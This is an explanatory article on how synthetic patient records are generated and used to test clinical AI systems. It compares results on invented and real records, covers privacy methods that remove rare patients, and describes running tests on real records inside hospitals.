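Synthea, an open-source program, simulates a person's life by following rules. One rule might give adults with high blood sugar a certain chance of developing diabetes each year, and another might then schedule their blood tests and prescriptions. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) points out that Synthea produces structured codes rather than doctors' narratives, so its records contain no odd abbreviations or text copied from old notes. Illnesses with separate rules also coincide only by chance. If two illnesses each affect 1% of people,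 one simulated person in 10,000 has both, even if the first often causes the second and the true figure is one in 500.

Another approach is to fit a statistical model to real records and use it to generate new ones. The Society of Actuaries (2026) describes a version for insurance claims that first generates fixed facts about each person and then that person's records over time. Such a model can reproduce common gaps and coding mistakes in the records it learned from, as well as common medical patterns. In *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), simple prediction programs trained on generated records were tested on real patients. They did about as well as programs trained on real records in two of four tasks and slightly worse in the other two. But a model learns little about a combination of illnesses that appears only twice in the records it learned from.

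A language model can also write the notes from a specification, as one does at Anterior. For Synthetic Hospital, Park and colleagues took 5,602 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and combined those with compatible ages, sexes and diagnoses into 1,268 patients. One 58-year-old man has a burst appendix with septic shock, a diabetic crisis eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that. Each event is plausible, but real files also contain many uneventful visits, which exam questions seldom describe.

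Language models can introduce errors. Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Clinical*, found that model-written mental health records were coherent but too vague clinically, with mistakes about medication and diagnostic procedures. The specification for the records can also be too simple. In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, every invented patient took a single antipsychotic, although people with serious mental illness often take several drugs. This was a deliberate simplification to keep a teaching example easy to follow.

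The table gives the usual result for each method when nobody adds errors on purpose.

| Feature of real records | Rules | Statistical model of coded data | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Absent | Common ones can survive | Mostly absent, apart from the model's own slips |
| Copied-forward text | No notes to copy | No notes to copy | Absent |
| Missing pages or entries | Mostly absent | Common gaps can survive | Absent |
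| Odd abbreviations | No notes | No notes | Rare |
| Rare combinations of illness | Only by chance | Often lost | Only if the specification asks for them |

### Failures that nobody thought to include

Evaluators can put some of these errors back. A team that knows about copied-forward text can ask for a file in which "no known allergies" keeps reappearing after an allergic reaction, but it cannot ask for an error nobody on the team has noticed. A language model may add variety nobody requested, but that variety comes from the model's tendencies rather than a particular hospital's record-keeping habits.

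Such an error can be found by luck, as happened with TrialTriage, a system that checks whether cancer patients qualify for early drug trials. Kern tested it on 90 invented patients with pancreatic cancer, 30 each from Claude, Gemini and Grok, in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (2026). A language model extracts seven facts, such as age and liver values, and fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.

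More than half of the results for Grok's patients disagreed with the answer key. The rules recognised only the term "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", and some of Grok's cases used "pancreatic cancer". Kern corrected the rule and ran all 90 cases again, and every answer was right. Because those 90 included the cases that had exposed the fault, the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules would handle another unexpected synonym. Using several models to write the cases helped, but all three worked from the same seven criteria as the rules.

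Kern is unusually specific about what the invented cases left untested. They were two or three sentences long, whereas real records contain repetition, conflicting notes and writing of very uneven quality. They did not reflect any real mix of patients, so they could not show whether TrialTriage works equally well for different groups. They also did not test the system on a list of more than 60 criteria, which real trials of this kind often have. Kern played the doctor who answers the system's queries, so the test did not show how quickly or clearly busy doctors would reply. Without real patients, it also could not test how the system handles confidential data. Kern concludes that the result shows that the system follows its own rules, but not how it would perform in a clinic.

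### Why privacy protection removes rare patients first

Synthetic records can put privacy at risk if they are modelled on real patients, but not if they are invented from textbooks or exam questions. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that synthetic notes as useful as real ones may carry the same privacy risks. A model trained on data that includes a patient with a very unusual set of illnesses might reproduce that patient's details almost exactly.

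Developers can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one person affects the model. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to what the model learns. For a count of patients, the standard version adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. This standard deviation is the same for every count, so the noise barely changes the counts for large groups but can be larger than the counts for small ones.

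| Patients with a given combination of illnesses | Typical error with ε = 1 | Typical error with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 5% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 471% |

With the stronger protection, a combination found in three patients could easily appear in none or in fifteen. Another method, k-anonymity, keeps a combination only if at least k people share it. With k = 10, all three patients are left out of the data, and a system that does worse with such patients will look safer than it is. *Measuring the gap* (Cornelius and Rinaldi, 2026) adds that privacy-focused methods of generating notes also remove the hospital's own writing style.

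Altering real cases, as the NOHARM physicians did, can also remove important details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), language models rewrote real notes, and the researchers trained prediction programs on the new versions. Performance barely dropped on three simple tasks, but it fell by 4–10% on assigning diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000, because the rewriting had lost fine details. Rewriting the notes in short pieces prevented much of this loss.

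### The same systems on synthetic and real records

Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven language models on invented and real breast cancer reports. The models had to find facts, such as the type of tumour, and enter them in a standard form. The test used 864 invented cases, 445 of which contained a fact to find, and 90 real reports with 6,651 facts. The table shows the share of these facts that each model extracted correctly.

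| Model | Invented cases | Real reports | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 96.4% | 83.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 95.1% | 77.6% | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 93.3% | 70.4% | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.0% | 67.3% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% | 28.4 |

(The published gaps of 11 to 32 points are slightly larger because they compare overall accuracy on the invented cases with the share of facts found in the real ones.)

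The invented cases ranked all seven models correctly, so they would have been enough for choosing the best one. But the share of facts the models missed was about four to six times as large in real reports, even though Hart and Bergamaschi had designed the invented cases to include ambiguous terms and complex situations. The invented cases would therefore have badly misled anyone using them to decide whether a model was safe enough.

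Messy writing may not explain the whole difference. The invented examples in the paper are single lines about one item, while the real reports contain an average of 74 facts each. A long, tidy invented report might also have been harder for the models than a single line. These models are old, and newer ones could have a smaller gap.

The order does not always survive. Cornelius and Rinaldi trained small models on invented notes to find details that identify patients, then tested them on more invented notes and on real hospital notes. The F1 scores were:

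| Detail to find | Invented notes | Real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 |
| Addresses | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| Dates | 0.945 | 0.430 |
| Names | 0.875 | 0.304 |

On the invented notes, the models were best at finding contact details and addresses, but in real notes they found these two least reliably. A hospital that trusted the results on invented notes could have released files that still contained addresses. The drop is so large partly because the models had learned from the same kind of invented note. In a similar study of notes about eviction, *SynthEHR-eviction*, one trained model's F1 score fell only from 0.920 on invented notes to 0.804 on published case reports, the hardest of the three sets. Models generally did better on real hospital notes than on the case reports, but worse than on the invented notes.

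Cornelius and Rinaldi also looked for warning signs that can be measured without labeling real notes. Differences in how often words and word pairs appear had a correlation of 0.54 with the loss in performance. A hospital could calculate these differences itself and tell an evaluator whether a set of invented notes resembles its own, although a correlation of that size means the loss could still be much larger or smaller than expected.

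Asking doctors whether records look real is a poor substitute for such comparisons. In the blind review that Iravane reports, clinicians told Anterior's files from real ones about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. He gives no sample size. If the clinicians made 50 judgements, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 74%.

Park and colleagues asked ten physicians to tell real records from synthetic ones. Each physician judged five of each kind, and together they were right 53% of the time. But the researchers had first put the real records into the synthetic format, which meant spelling out abbreviated laboratory tests and medication schedules and removing sections that only one kind of record had. This stopped the physicians from judging by layout, but it also removed some of the mess that can make real files hard for software. Park and colleagues acknowledge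 that Synthetic Hospital does not simulate missing information, contradictions or documentation errors.

### What invented records do better

The right answer for a real patient file may be unknown. If a model leaves kidney disease off a patient's list of problems, it may have missed the disease, or the doctors may never have written it down. Synthetic Hospital largely removes this doubt by setting most of the answers before a language model writes the notes. Its records are tidy but can still be difficult. The best of ten models scored 0.73 when listing patients' diagnoses. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on a small subset, and the best physician scored 0.89.

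Invented records are also easy to share, which lets other researchers repeat a test or find mistakes in it. Kern could publish all 90 TrialTriage cases with the answers and did not need approval from an ethics board.

Evaluators can also write synthetic records of rare, hazardous cases. For *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, physicians wrote 108 scan reports, balanced across chosen stages of the disease, without waiting for enough real patients at each stage. Anterior can similarly test a new customer's rare cases before that customer sends any files. If the system fails on a sound synthetic record, the developers have found a real fault, even if the rest of the test is unrealistic. A pass is much weaker evidence, so *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, which used only synthetic cancer records, describes its results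 as an upper bound on performance.

### Testing on real records without releasing them

Most published tests still don't use real patient data. Only 5% of the 519 studies in a *JAMA* review covering January 2022 to February 2024 did, according to Inside Precision Medicine. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, including 19 randomised trials. The two reviews selected and classified studies differently, which probably explains part of the rise from 5% to 23%. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies (24%) used real patient data, and another 48 did not make clear where their data came from.

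Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that she and her colleagues are trying to get hospitals' data on how they use AI, along with anonymised inputs (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*). Researchers can already apply for some anonymised collections. The real records in the Synthetic Hospital review came from one of these, MIMIC-IV, which is open only to credentialed researchers who sign an agreement. But contracts like Anterior's rule out even anonymised copies.

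The alternative is for an evaluator to send the software and a fixed scoring method to the hospital. The hospital's staff then run the test on its real patient records and share only the totals.

Oracle, which sells record systems to hospitals, has tried something similar, though as a company and not inside a single hospital. In *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026) wanted to make a set of Synthea patients more realistic. They had the set for testing software that spots overdue care, such as a missed blood sugar test. They compared it with a group of real patients, using only that group's totals and averages, never individual records.

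| | Original set | Revised set | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 79.4% | 72.2% | 67.0% |
| Items with enough data to act on | 12.8% | 20.1% | 29.9% |
| Patients with no such item | 38.9% | 3.1% | 30.5% |
| Descriptions starting with one of the three commonest words | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |

The revision brought the first two figures closer to those of real patients but moved the other two much further away. The average gap between the synthetic and real figures grew from 9.7 to 30.7. Bazgir and colleagues treat realism inside the test set and similarity to real patients as separate goals. This seems too generous to the revised set. Almost a third of the real patients had nothing for the software to act on, and the revised set hardly tests this situation, an omission nobody would have noticed without the real totals.

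The totals also showed that race was unknown for 65% of the real patients and language for 64%, while the synthetic Synthea records were much more complete. Software that needs to know a patient's language could therefore do well on the synthetic records and fail for most of the real patients. Bazgir and colleagues also ran their software on a sample of the real patients, but published only its average scores. The lowest, 0.61, was for how well the output used dates.

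When a hospital tests this way, outsiders cannot read the failures or check the scoring, so the hospital's own clinicians have to do both. The hospital may also withhold very small counts to protect patients, and these could include the rare failures that matter most. Cornelius and Rinaldi note that many hospitals use small models because these can run entirely on the hospital's own computers. The largest commercial models usually run on the developer's computers, so a hospital that wants to test one has to send patient records out under a contract. Iravane says that most of Anterior's contracts prohibit deriving any information from the records, so some contracts may not allow even a table of scores.
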